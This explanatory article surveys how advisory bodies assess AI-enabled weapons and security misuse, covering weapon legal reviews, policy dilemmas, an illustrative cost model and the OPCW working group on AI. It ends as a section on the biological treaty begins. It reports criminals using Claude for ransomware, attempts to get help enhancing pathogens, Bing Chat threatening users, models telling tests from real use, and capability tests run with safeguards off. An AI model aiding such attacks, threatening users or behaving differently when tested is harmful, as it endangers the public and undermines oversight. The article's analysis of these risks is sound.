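# Assessing AI-enabled weapons and security risks before or after harm: the work of scientific advisory bodies

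## What advisory bodies assess, and at what point

A scientific advisory body is a group of experts formally appointed by a government, a treaty organisation or the United Nations to assess technical questions. Its members advise but do not decide policy. In security matters, they explain what a new technology makes possible, and how soon, to ministers and diplomats who usually cannot judge that themselves. Artificial intelligence (AI) raises two large questions for these bodies: what weapons that use AI can do, and what criminals, terrorists or hostile states can do with AI that companies built for civilian customers.

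In anticipatory assessment, experts try to assess a risk before it harms anyone, using research, tests, forecasts and early signs. Reactive assessment, also called post-incident review, is the study of an incident that has already happened. A standing threat assessment would be a permanent process in which experts collect evidence, grade threats, issue warnings and check their own record on a fixed cycle. Whether the evidence justifies building one for AI is an open question.

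### Four kinds of body

Some boards belong to a weapons treaty. The OPCW, in *Science Advice, Science Diplomacy and Science Communication* (2019), describes the Scientific Advisory Board of the Chemical Weapons Convention as an independent source of advice on science that bears on the treaty. (The OPCW is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries the convention out.)

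International panels on AI assess developments in the technology as they arise, with no list of banned substances to guide them. The newest is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which UN member states agreed to establish in 2025. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), places the panel among efforts on civilian AI.

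National advisory committees work for one government, often in secret. In January 2026 the US defence department, which now also calls itself the War Department, decided to merge its Defense Science Board and its Defense Innovation Board into a single committee. The War Department (2026) promised "speed and clarity" from the change. The Department of Defense's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* (2026) announced a closed three-day meeting in Huntsville, Alabama, in May, where members were to hear classified briefings and vote on findings and recommendations. The agenda covered the future status of a missile test site on Kwajalein Atoll and did not include AI. US law requires the department to announce even closed meetings, so outsiders can learn the date and topic and send in a written statement, but they cannot hear the evidence.

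Government institutes that test AI models are advisory bodies only in a loose sense, since they are state offices rather than panels of appointed outsiders. They matter here because they run experiments that the other bodies can only read about. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a directorate of the science ministry, studies what advanced models can do. But being part of government has drawbacks. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, November 2026) reported that the American counterpart had no permanent leader, that its staff were reporting to the White House, and that it had stopped publishing its research. When an institute stops publishing, other advisers lose access to its test results.

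### Weapons and misuse

An AI-enabled weapon is a weapon, or a system that supports decisions on the use of force, in which AI performs a significant function. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) compares the two main types. Once activated, an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. It need not contain AI, and some classifications include landmines. A decision support system filters intelligence, predicts enemy movements or proposes targets, and a person then decides what to do. In Gaza, for example, Israel has reportedly used a system called Habsora, "the Gospel", to recommend targets from pooled intelligence, while a human operator formally authorises each strike.

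If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a combatant, it attacks unless something stops it. The same mistake by a decision support system causes death only if a person accepts it and acts on it. But Blanchard and Bruun also show that one kind of system can easily become hard to distinguish from the other. The American Patriot air defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the machine does. An operator who quickly approves recommendations without really checking them is using a support system almost as an autonomous weapon. Experts therefore cannot tell which of the two an army has by examining only the hardware and software, because the answer depends on settings, orders and working habits that outsiders rarely see.

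Security misuse is the use of AI by states, criminals or terrorists to attack computer systems or develop weapons, including missiles and chemical and biological weapons. *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025) describes a case that the AI company Anthropic disclosed in August 2025, in which criminals had used its model Claude to plan and carry out parts of ransomware operations, including choosing which data to steal and how much money to demand. The paper also cites an experiment showing that generative AI could design new toxic molecules.

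These two examples are different kinds of evidence, since the ransomware had victims and the molecules were a demonstration. Boulanin and colleagues sort risks into known and speculative ones partly on this basis, and they report that experts disagree about how likely and how severe many of the scenarios are. They also find that AI lowers the skill some attacks require, lets a small group work at a much larger scale, and may make new kinds of harm possible. Testers try to measure this gain, called uplift, by how much better someone performs a harmful task with AI than with other available tools, such as a search engine or a textbook. A chatbot that only repeats what those tools provide gives little uplift.

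### Capability, intent and access

A threat is real only when someone wants to do harm, a tool exists that can do it, and that person can get the tool. Analysts call these conditions intent, capability and access. For example, Boulanin and colleagues note that many small commercial drones can now navigate by themselves and follow people and objects. DJI, the largest maker, says that it opposes any use of its products as weapons, but armies use them on a massive scale in Ukraine. The capability came from the civilian market, and access required only buying a drone. The intent changed, and engineers could not have detected that by examining the drones.

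Scientists mostly judge capability. A chemist can say whether a route to a nerve agent works, but governments use informants, intercepted messages and customs records to learn whether a particular group wants the agent and has begun to buy the ingredients. Careful technical authors acknowledge this limit. In *Artificial Intelligence Beyond Weapons*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Grand-Clément (2023) mapped what AI could do in 18 military tasks that come before target selection, both at the time of writing and up to about 2035. Grand-Clément covers only technical feasibility, not how far any armed force has adopted the technology, and warns that a feasible capability will not necessarily be used in operations.

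The newest tests of AI models have the same limit. On 1 December 2026 the UK institute published results from its hardest simulated network, which has stronger defences than its predecessors and no planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two OpenAI models broke through in every completed run. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed in every attempt. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results measure what the models can do without them. A criminal with an ordinary account would face those safeguards and should get less out of the models.

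Scientists can contribute more to questions about access than the usual division of labour suggests, because they can help estimate how much a capability will be restricted, and for how long, without secret intelligence. AISI has compared closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and whose safeguards a skilled user can remove. Two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber performance of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. If it stays close to this size, a cyber capability that companies now keep behind safeguards will be available without them within a year.

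Intent is still the hardest thing to assess, and technical experts depend on agencies with secret sources to assess it. The UK institute built its harder simulations in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of the country's signals intelligence agency. In December, the NCSC told all organisations that progress in frontier AI had changed the risks they face (NCSC, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, 2026). An advisory body without such a partner can report that an attack has become possible, but it has much less basis for saying that one is coming. A warning can be scientifically correct and still lead to costly action against a threat that never materialises.

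### From research result to investigation

A threat usually develops in stages. Someone publishes a result, someone else builds a working tool from it, an army or a criminal group obtains and uses the tool, and investigators arrive afterwards. Each stage leaves different evidence, and different people can examine it.

| Stage | What there is to examine | Who mostly assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Research result | Papers, laboratory demonstrations | Treaty boards and international panels |
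| Working capability | A model or weapon that performs the task in a test | Testing institutes, national advisory committees |
| Acquisition | Contracts, purchases, downloads, training | Legal reviewers for a state's own weapons; intelligence services for everybody else's |
| Use | Attacks, captured equipment, company logs | Armed forces, intelligence and cyber agencies, AI companies |
| Investigation | Wreckage, records, witnesses | Post-incident reviewers |

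Assessment in the top three rows is anticipatory. At the research stage, it is often horizon scanning, a structured search for early signs of developments that may matter later. At the later of these stages, assessors can agree in advance on indicators, observable signs that a threat is growing or receding. The shrinking lag of open models would be a good indicator. The fourth row is mixed because harm has begun, but a first small attack can still be a warning of larger ones.

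With AI, the stages do not always come in order. A ransomware gang subscribes to its tools, so there is no procurement process to observe. An army may receive its targeting software as a service that the supplier retrains every few weeks, which returns a system already in use to development. Assessors who wait for a conventional procurement may miss the acquisition.

### The legal review of new weapons

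International law already requires one check before a weapon is used. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, states that have joined the protocol must review any new weapon, means or method of warfare that they study, develop, acquire or adopt. They must determine whether using it would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The idea dates back at least to the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, in which governments renounced small explosive bullets and reserved the right to consider future inventions.

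*A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (Lawand, 2006), written for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes how states should review a weapon. Reviewers first ask whether a treaty or customary rule bans the weapon outright, as with poison. If none does, they ask whether its normal use would comply with the general rules, such as the rule against weapons that cannot be aimed at a specific military target. Where no rule applies, they consider the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. They can reject the weapon, ask for changes, or approve it on conditions that then go into the orders of the troops who use it. Lawand wants the review to start at the design stage and finish before anyone signs a production or purchase contract, partly to spare states the expense of a weapon they are not allowed to use. A state buying a weapon cannot rely on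 the legal opinion of the manufacturer or another state. Any later modification calls for a new review.

Few states are known to conduct the reviews that the law requires. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, counts more than 170 states that have joined the protocol and cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to conduct reviews. Some may review in secret, but Buchan thinks many probably do not meet the obligation. The United States and Israel, which have not joined, conduct reviews as a matter of policy.

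Even a conscientious review examines one weapon at a time. A particular purchase or project triggers it, and the reviewers work for the state that wants the weapon. They need to consider only the weapon's normal or expected use; Lawand notes that a state has no duty to foresee every misuse. If an army wants to buy a system that recommends targets, its lawyers will ask whether the system can comply with the law when used as the army plans. Their task does not include asking whether ten other armies will field cheaper copies, or what happens to a crisis when both sides choose targets in seconds. Each system could pass its own review while the overall danger grew. *Legal Reviews of Military AI* (Goussac and Liivoja, 2026) adds that reviewers apply existing rules and cannot settle which uses of AI should be off-limits or how much human involvement the law should demand.

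AI also makes the single review harder to do well. Goussac and Liivoja observe that reviewers have to foresee a weapon's effects, yet AI systems can be opaque, fail in conditions their training data did not cover, and change after delivery. Private companies also hold much of the information. It is also unclear which systems require review. Autonomous weapons plainly fall under Article 36, but Blanchard and Bruun report that states have not systematically addressed whether decision-support systems do. The ICRC holds that a decision-support system requires review if it forms part of a weapon platform or influences how troops use weapons.

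One proposed fix is to base the review duty on Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions as well, which commits states to respect the law of war and ensure respect for it. Goussac and Liivoja favour this because the wording is not limited to new weapons or to the period before fielding, so it would cover software that changes in service. Buchan agrees that the article implies a review before a weapon reaches the battlefield, but says this duty differs from the one in Article 36, which begins earlier and covers every rule of international law that binds the state. Neither reading does much to address security misuse. If a criminal uses a chatbot to attack a hospital, no weapons lawyer will have reviewed the chatbot, because no state set out to acquire it as a weapon.

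Anyone assessing the trend or the misuse has to work from scattered evidence: theory, the record of earlier advisory boards, forecasts, experiments, reports of misuse and reviews of past incidents. They need to establish what experts can learn from each of these early enough for a government to act, and how reliably.

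## The case for assessing before harm, and the case against

### Collingridge's dilemma

Advisers who wait until a technology's harms are obvious often find that the technology has become hard to change. David Collingridge described this problem, now known as Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). At first, people can still redirect a technology but know too little about its effects to justify doing so. Later the effects are plain, but by then "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

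Collingridge's example was the car, as Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Today everyone can see the damage, but changing the car means changing many other things that have grown up around it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, adds that change also becomes politically harder, because by the time regulators know what they want, the people who profit from the technology are numerous and organised.

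Collingridge thought that early prediction was impossible and that calculations of expected gain were therefore useless. He advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, where a mistake shows up quickly, does little damage and can be undone. Genus and Stirling draw attention to related advice that later writers have neglected, such as keeping several technical options open and relying on many small units instead of a few very large ones. Taken at full strength, the argument counts against anticipatory assessment, because a committee would be wasting its time trying to foresee effects that nobody can foresee.

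Croy answers persuasively that being able to correct mistakes costs money, and nobody can decide how much to spend on this without some idea of how often mistakes will happen and how bad they will be. An army that buys a targeting system and keeps enough trained staff to work without it is following Collingridge's advice, but how many staff it needs depends on how often the system will fail. Collingridge's remedy therefore needs the kind of forecast he had ruled out. Croy also points out that ignorance comes in degrees. The effects of the electric car in 1990 were much easier to forecast than those of the petrol car in 1908.

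Since 1980, governments have often escaped the dilemma. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, they have done well where a technology was new but harmed people in a familiar way. A new kind of factory, for example, still emits pollutants whose chemistry scientists understand. Governments have had more trouble with broad, loosely defined capabilities, and with risks that depend on how people and states respond to an invention. AI-enabled weapons and security misuse pose both familiar and unfamiliar risks. Toxicologists know how nerve agents kill, and that knowledge still applies when AI helps design one. But the outcome of a crisis in which two armies let software choose targets depends on how frightened leaders act, which no laboratory can test. Early assessment should therefore work better for AI threats that cause harm in familiar ways.

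### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report* describes a newer version of the problem. Governments initiated this review of the science at a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The first edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), calls the problem the "evidence dilemma". Because AI progresses rapidly, some risks appear in leaps. Students' use of AI to cheat, for example, went from negligible to widespread within a year. The faster a risk appears, the harder it is to manage by reacting and the more useful preparation becomes. But while the evidence is incomplete, officials cannot tell whether the risk will appear or whether it already has. Early action may turn out to be unnecessary, but the harm may come first if officials wait for proof. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second edition, add that early measures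 can do harm themselves, and that governments may get stuck with ones that do not work.

The two dilemmas differ in what goes wrong later. Collingridge assumed that evidence accumulates as people use a technology, and worried that the technology would become harder to control in the meantime. Bengio and colleagues worry that evidence stays scarce even as the technology spreads. AI companies don't share much of what they know about their models. Tests before release do not reliably predict what a model will do in ordinary use, and models can increasingly distinguish the two. An advisory body can do more about the second dilemma, because some of the missing evidence already exists or can be bought. Nobody in 1908 could have commissioned a study of smog from millions of cars, but a government today can pay for tests of an AI model or require its developer to hand over its own test results.

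The first edition also describes early-warning systems that may ease the dilemma. In some, new evidence of a risk triggers measures agreed in advance. Others require a developer to show that a model is safe before releasing it. In both cases, people debate what to do before the evidence arrives, which saves time once it does.

Officials and companies have since adopted the idea. The state-commissioned *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes the dilemma and concludes that well-designed policy should itself help produce evidence faster. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects waiting for conclusive evidence where the harm would be severe, though it concedes that precautions based on thin evidence are more likely to backfire. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work.)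 Safeguards are easier to design once engineers know how a capability arises, so the paper puts off addressing some other risks until more is known, which assumes that capabilities will seldom jump.

Others want stronger proof before governments act. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes several of them, including members of the US Congress who opposed a California AI bill in 2024, arguing that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Casper and colleagues reply that this standard screens out harms that have no precedent. Their example is the space shuttle Challenger, which was destroyed on its tenth flight in 1986, after nine successful flights had helped engineers discount warnings. They also show that defenders of tobacco and fossil fuels called for more evidence to delay action. That history is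 a good reason to check who is asking for more evidence, but it does not make the request wrong.

They also argue, more usefully, that it makes little sense to demand strong evidence before adopting rules meant to produce evidence, such as requirements that companies disclose what they know. The same reasoning applies to an assessment body, because it produces evidence and forbids nothing. Demanding proof is more reasonable when the body issues a warning and a government has to decide whether to spend heavily in response.

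### When incidents teach enough

Waiting until after harm to assess a risk is sometimes the better policy, particularly when incidents are frequent, victims can recover, and investigators can find out what went wrong. If one type of attack happens 10 times a year, reviewers can expect 100 cases over ten years, enough to find patterns and see whether a remedy helped. If another type happens 0.01 times a year, or once a century on average, they can expect 0.1 cases over the same period, and there is about a 90% chance that they will have none. Reviewers who waited for a case of the second type would have nothing to study until a catastrophe had already happened.

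Aviation and nuclear power seem to contradict this, since both have become very safe even though disasters are rare. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that operators record many small failures that hurt nobody and use them to learn about the large ones. They also run a limited number of facilities, or highly standardised ones, with several layers of protection, so a lesson learned in one place soon reaches the others.

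Security misuse of AI is harder to learn from than aviation incidents. Unlike a pilot who makes a mistake, someone who tries and fails to make a poison has no reason to report it. An AI company can search its own logs, but nobody keeps logs when a user downloads a model and runs it at home. Outsiders may learn little even from harmless, public incidents. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes sent users threatening messages. Microsoft fixed the problem, but Casper and colleagues complain that it never published a report on the cause.

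The case for assessing before harm also depends on whether the damage can be repaired. Regulators have often let a technology spread and cleaned up afterwards, as they did with polluting cars, but *Social Control of Technological Risks* notes that this counts as success only if the damage is neither sudden nor irreversible. A hospital with good backups can restore its files after a ransomware attack, though patients may suffer in the meantime. Nobody can recall a pathogen that has begun to spread. A government can therefore learn much of what it needs to know about common cybercrime from past attacks, but for an engineered epidemic it has to rely mostly on what experts can work out beforehand.

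### A worked illustration

A simple model can show when early assessment is worth its cost. The numbers below are an illustration and do not estimate any real threat. For one threat in one year:

Annual net value = p·w·(eH − A) − (1 − p)·f·A − c

Here p is the chance that the threat strikes that year, and w is the chance that a warning comes in time and the government acts on it. H is the harm, e is the share of that harm that action averts, and A is the cost of acting. In a year when no threat strikes, f is the chance that a false alarm leads the government to spend A for nothing. Running the process costs c.

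Suppose w is 0.3, e is 0.5, H is $100 billion, A is $1 billion, f is 0.1 and c is $20 million. A timely warning then averts $50 billion of harm for $1 billion, a gain of $49 billion. Because a timely warning comes for only three threats in ten, the average gain per threat is $14.7 billion. With these values, whether assessing before harm is worthwhile depends on how likely the threat is.

| Yearly chance of the threat (p) | Expected gain from warnings | Expected cost of false alarms | Cost of the process | Net value |
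|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $294.0m | $98.0m | $20m | +$176.0m |
| About 0.8% | $119.2m | $99.2m | $20m | 0 |
| 0.2% | $29.4m | $99.8m | $20m | −$90.4m |

False alarms cost about five times as much as the process itself. If assessors halved their false-alarm rate, the process would pay for itself against a threat with a yearly probability of just under 0.5%, instead of 0.8%. If they gave timely warnings half as often, that threshold would rise to about 1.6%. A government deciding whether to fund such a body should therefore worry more about its accuracy than its budget. Realistic values for w and f can come only from the record of past warnings.

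Even when the benefits of early assessment outweigh its harms, false alarms would far outnumber useful warnings. At a yearly chance of 2%, a century brings two threats on average, and assessors give timely warning of 0.6 of them. They also raise nearly ten false alarms, or about 16 for every warning that helps. In the model, ministers keep listening, but in practice they would probably start to ignore the warnings, and w would fall.

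Governments can improve these odds by responding in stages. If they first respond to a warning with only a few more tests or a tighter export check, a false alarm might cost $10 million rather than $1 billion, and they can delay the large spending until the warning is confirmed. But this takes longer, and confirmation may come too late if the threat is moving fast.

The formula also uses a single figure for the harm, though a threat can come in many sizes and the largest matter most. If p is 0.2% but H is $1 trillion, the loss of $90 million becomes a gain of about $180 million. The formula also omits the cost of delay, which favours acting early where a harm spreads exponentially. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that in such cases the costs of waiting often multiply, while those of early measures often only add up.

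Other omissions weaken the case for early assessment. A false alarm can do far more damage than one wasted payment. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over unconventional weapons that Iraq turned out not to have. The model also compares early assessment with doing nothing, although post-incident review is useful when a threat can strike more than once. Finally, it treats p as fixed, although a published warning might change p by deterring attackers or by teaching them something useful.

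### Imagined threats and current ones

In *Possible Is Not Plausible*, Arnold and Mauroni (2026) draw on long experience in US arms control and in chemical and biological defence to argue that attention to imagined threats can crowd out attention to current ones. They note that Russia continues to use chloropicrin, a choking agent, in Ukraine, while hypothetical bioweapons made with AI get the headlines. They argue that people still treat what is possible as plausible, a habit they trace to the years after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when people from neighbouring or unrelated fields filled the debate with untested scenarios. The US government has since closed several of the forums where specialists could have corrected this habit, and in 2024 it stopped funding a University of Maryland project that collects data on unconventional weapons and violent non-state groups.

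A new assessment body could engage in threat inflation, which means presenting a danger as larger or closer than the evidence supports. Experts hired to look for threats from AI have an incentive to find some, since several years without finding any makes their budget look wasted. They also know that people will blame them more for a missed attack than for an unnecessary warning.

Arnold and Mauroni themselves suggest the best reply. They warn against widening the definition of biological weapons without a real-world threat assessment, and they want officials to test the assumptions behind each scenario and use more data on current trends. A body that graded current and possible threats on one scale would do much of this. Chloropicrin would rank at the top for likelihood because it is already in use, and anyone ranking an AI-designed virus above it overall would have to argue for that openly.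 But such a body would answer the objection only if the same experts covered old weapons as well as new ones, and could report that an AI threat is minor without endangering their jobs.

The AI threat has also become somewhat less hypothetical. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) cites five cases, which Anthropic made public in September 2026, of people who hid their location and tried to get Claude to help them make pathogens or toxins more dangerous. These cases are evidence of interest and perhaps of intent, though a researcher with lawful aims might also hide their location to get around a company's regional restrictions. They do not show that anyone could have built a weapon with the answers.

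### What a published warning can do

An assessment can help someone cause the harm it describes, a risk that specialists call an information hazard. If a report explains which step in producing a toxin has become easier with AI, a would-be poisoner learns where to begin. The research can also be risky. Bengio and colleagues note that testing a model for some dangerous capabilities may require evaluators to prompt it to do parts of the work of developing a weapon.

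The usual way to keep a published assessment from helping attackers is to include its conclusions and methods but withhold technical details. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, an essay on the ethics of building up arms, suggests this for the testing of military AI. The United States already does something similar with its legal reviews of weapons, disclosing how it conducts them but not what it finds about a particular weapon. Ministers can still use an assessment without the technical details an attacker needs, because they mainly need to know how serious a threat is and how soon it may arrive. But outsiders cannot check a conclusion without seeing the evidence, so the secrecy that keeps technical details from criminals also protects exaggerated threats from criticism. One remedy is to have a separate group of scientists with security clearance review the secret part.

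Rival states also read assessments. In a security dilemma, one state arms to protect itself, others feel less safe and arm in turn, and all end up in more danger. According to *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, this is more likely when attack seems to have the advantage over defence, and when states cannot tell whether a rival's weapons are meant for attack or defence. AI makes both problems worse. States may believe that a force acting at machine speed would win before a slower one could respond. Satellites can count missile silos but cannot show what software a drone is running, and any estimate of that software soon goes out of date.

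If a national board reports that a rival is ahead in autonomous weapons, generals at home can use the report to demand faster deployment with less testing, and the rival can take it as a reason to hurry too. The essay recommends that governments avoid claims of decisive advantage and talk of an "AI arms race". It also recommends confidence-building measures, which are exchanges of information meant to reduce suspicion. For example, states could agree on common definitions, tell one another how they test military AI, or explain how to shut a system down safely. Sharing some of this could also help an adversary build more reliable weapons, and the essay leaves each state to weigh that risk against the danger of an adversary's untested weapons.

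Silence would not reassure rivals either, because their intelligence services make their own estimates and may assume the worst where information is missing. A sober public assessment could correct those estimates if rivals trusted it. They are more likely to trust an international panel than a defence ministry's own board, which answers to people with an interest in larger budgets. The objection is therefore much stronger against national assessments that rank countries against each other than against joint work on what the technology can do.

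### Probabilities nobody can check

Critics also argue that the probabilities are too uncertain to use. Casper and colleagues quote the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who consider it meaningless to estimate the probability of a risk from AGI because there are no past data to calibrate predictions against. In the worked model, early assessment saves money if the yearly chance of an attack is 2% but loses money if it is 0.2%, and it is hard to tell from experience which figure is right. Even at 2%, the chance of 50 years without an attack is more than one in three. Ruling out the higher figure with 95% confidence would take about 150 years without an attack, assuming the technology stayed the same.

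Governments nevertheless estimate probabilities of this kind in other fields. Bunn (2026) recalls in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* that President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis at about one in three. In 2022, US agencies estimated a 50% chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea. Neither estimate can be checked, because each describes a crisis that will not be repeated. These examples show that leaders and their agencies feel a need for such estimates, but not that the estimates were accurate.

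A better reply is that a government has to judge probability either way. If it waits, it is acting as though the threat were unlikely or early action useless. Small chances also accumulate, as Bunn stresses in the nuclear case. A yearly chance of one in a thousand comes to almost 10% over a century. With the illustrative figures above, advisers would not need to choose between 1.5% and 3%, because both are well above the break-even point of 0.8%. They would only have to say whether the probability of the threat is probably above or below that point, and how sure they are. If their estimates ranged from 0.1% to 5%, the government could not use the model to decide whether to act. It could still pay for tests and monitoring to narrow the range, and hold back the expensive measures until it had.

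The objection is also weaker for some threats than for others. Narayanan and Kapoor are writing about an event with no precedent. Cyberattacks, however, happen every day, so assessors can make forecasts and check within a few months how often they were right. For an engineered epidemic, assessors would have to rely on their record with other questions and hope that their skill carries over.

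## Treaty bodies compared: chemical and biological weapons

AI poses much the same problem for the treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons. Software that helps a chemist find a medicine, or a biologist design a harmless virus, can also help someone make a poison or a pathogen. The Chemical Weapons Convention has had a permanent Scientific Advisory Board since the 1990s. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no such body, and diplomats have spent almost four years negotiating over one. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, listed the lack of such a body among the treaty's weaknesses on 7 December 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

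The chemical and biological weapons treaties both ban agents according to their intended use, so a new nerve agent or virus designed with AI would already be illegal as a weapon, without scientists having to extend the ban. But officials still have to know what to look for. Chemical inspectors work largely from lists of named substances, so they could miss a new agent in a routine inspection even though it is illegal. Scientific advisers can tell governments where such gaps are emerging.

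### The chemical treaty's board

The chemical weapons treaty requires a scientific board, so member states have not had to negotiate one since. Member states nominate scientists, and the Director-General of the OPCW, the treaty's organisation, appoints 25 of them. They serve as individuals, for at most two consecutive three-year terms. They advise the Director-General, who passes their advice on to member states and can add a view on how to respond. For example, the Board's five-yearly review of science and the Director-General's response to it were issued with the same date in February 2023.

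When a subject needs more specialised knowledge than the Board has, the Director-General can set up a temporary working group without a vote of the member states. The group consists of Board members and outsiders and has a fixed mandate and an end date. The Director-General announced a group on AI in July 2024, and it began work on 1 January 2025.

The Board had been watching the field for more than a decade by then. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the group's final report, traces this interest to 2012, when the Board noted the growth of shared databases of biologically active chemicals. A workshop in Brazil discussed uses of AI in 2017. The Board's 2018 review had a section on AI and big data, and its 2023 review advised the OPCW to monitor AI-assisted chemistry closely. Each review could build on the last, which no one-off commission can offer. But progress was slow, with almost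 seven years between the 2018 section and the first day of a group devoted to the subject.

### One year on AI

The group had 15 members from 14 countries, drawn from the Board, universities and the chemical and technology industries. Board member Catharina Müller-Buschbaum chaired it. The full group met in The Hague in April 2025, in Shanghai in June and in The Hague again in September, with regular video calls between meetings. A smaller team drafted the report in December, and the OPCW published it in March 2026. The two leading AI powers both supported this inquiry into how AI could be misused. The United States and the European Union paid for the work, and China hosted the Shanghai meeting.

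The group heard 26 presentations: 13 from invited experts, ten from its own members and three from OPCW staff who work on verification and inspections. The report calls the outside speakers' perspectives the primary foundation for its recommendations. Its evidence is therefore mostly experts' judgement about their own fields, rather than test results such as those from an uplift test. That judgement is useful, but it depends on who was invited.

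Four subgroups divided the work. The first studied planning and automating chemical synthesis. The second looked at how the OPCW could use AI on its own data, such as the declarations in which states report their chemical activities. The third covered predicting chemical properties and combining readings from several sensors, and the fourth covered simulation and training. Misuse came up mostly in the first subgroup and somewhat in the third.

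This division followed from the mandate, which asked about opportunities as well as risks, and it shaped the recommendations. Seven of the report's 16 recommendations concern the OPCW's own systems, staff and training, including a secure chatbot and virtual-reality exercises for inspectors. The threat assessment is one part of a larger document about modernising the organisation.

### Synthesis, automation and signs of misuse

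Chemists often plan how to make a molecule by working backwards through simpler molecules that could produce it until they reach ones they can buy, a method called retrosynthesis. AI tools can now propose these routes and suggest reaction conditions, and others predict a molecule's properties, including its toxicity. The OPCW report finds that these tools are already changing areas of chemistry that matter to the treaty. They could help the organisation anticipate new agents that are not on its lists. They could also reduce the time and expertise someone needs to design or modify a toxic chemical.

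Somebody still has to carry out a proposed route, and much of a chemist's skill is tacit, meaning that people learn it by practice and struggle to write it down. The need for this skill has been one of the main obstacles for amateurs, so the group paid particular attention to automated laboratories. In a cloud laboratory, a customer sends instructions over the internet and machines do the experiment. In a self-driving laboratory, AI also uses the results of each experiment to choose the next. The group found such systems mostly in advanced research, but expects them to spread as suppliers sell modular equipment and remote access.

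If that happens, some warning signs will become less useful. An investigator who suspects a weapons programme might look for a trained chemist, a suitable building and purchases of glassware, but a customer of a remote automated laboratory needs none of these. The evidence would instead be in the records of the company that runs the machines, which treaty inspectors have no established routine for examining.

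The report therefore recommends that the OPCW develop a list of indicators of AI misuse for national authorities. It suggests four possible entries:

- someone acquires or makes toxic or listed chemicals, or close relatives of them, without a legitimate reason
- a user's queries on a synthesis platform follow an unusual pattern
- a user sends sensitive queries through an anonymised connection
- someone rapidly produces trial quantities of new precursors, the ingredients of a final product

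These are sensible starting points, but they need a lot of work before a customs officer or police force could use them. Companies would see the queries first, and the report does not propose that the treaty oblige them to tell anyone. Honest chemists also do many of these things. People who develop medicines and pesticides routinely produce new compounds quickly and hide their searches from competitors. Suppose, as an illustration, that a platform has 100,000 users, that one is malicious, and that an indicator catches that user but wrongly flags 1% of the others. Investigators would have to clear about 1,000 innocent people for each real case. They would need to combine several indicators and know how often each occurs in ordinary research. The group suggests drawing up the list in workshops with national experts, which would be a good place to collect those figures.

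Another recommendation is for the OPCW to explore AI tools that map the chemicals related to known warfare agents, including possible synthesis routes that use uncontrolled ingredients. The map would show defenders which purchases to watch, but it would also be an information hazard because attackers could use it to find those routes.

### An assessment with an expiry date

The group chose to study developments directly relevant to the treaty and to leave aside "speculative or long-term technological possibilities". Because the members could hear from people who build and use the tools, other chemists can check most of their statements. They also avoided the kind of untested scenario that Arnold and Mauroni criticize. However, the report offers little help with sudden jumps in capability, where the case for looking ahead is strongest, and it doesn't tell governments what automated chemistry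 might allow in 2035.

Near-term assessments also go out of date quickly, so the group concluded that no single, time-limited assessment could remain sufficient and made continued monitoring its first recommendation. This could mean periodic reviews by OPCW staff, meetings of experts, small focus groups within the Board, or a mixture of these. Its second recommendation was formal monitoring of automated laboratories, with technical assessments and exercises based on real uses.

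This recommendation is the strongest support for a permanent process in the chemical case, because it comes from people who had just tried a temporary one. Members of an expert panel have an interest in recommending more such panels, but the dates support the recommendation. The group's report came about 20 months after the group was announced, several times the recent lag between closed and open models in cyber tests. Chemistry may move at a different pace, but a report that takes 20 months can easily describe tools that most users have already replaced. Still, the recommendation is much looser than a standing threat assessment. It includes no fixed cycle, no scale for grading threats and no later check of which judgements were right.

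The group's mandate ended on 31 December 2025, before its report appeared, so its members could not stay on to update the findings or press for action. *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, a presentation by Hotchkiss, the Board's secretary, and Mousannif, the group's vice-chair, describes the analysis as policy-neutral and leaves political considerations to the Director-General and the member states. Hiring data scientists and building secure computer systems will take money, which a scientific board cannot provide. The monitoring could start more cheaply with the Board's existing members.

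### A board for the biological treaty

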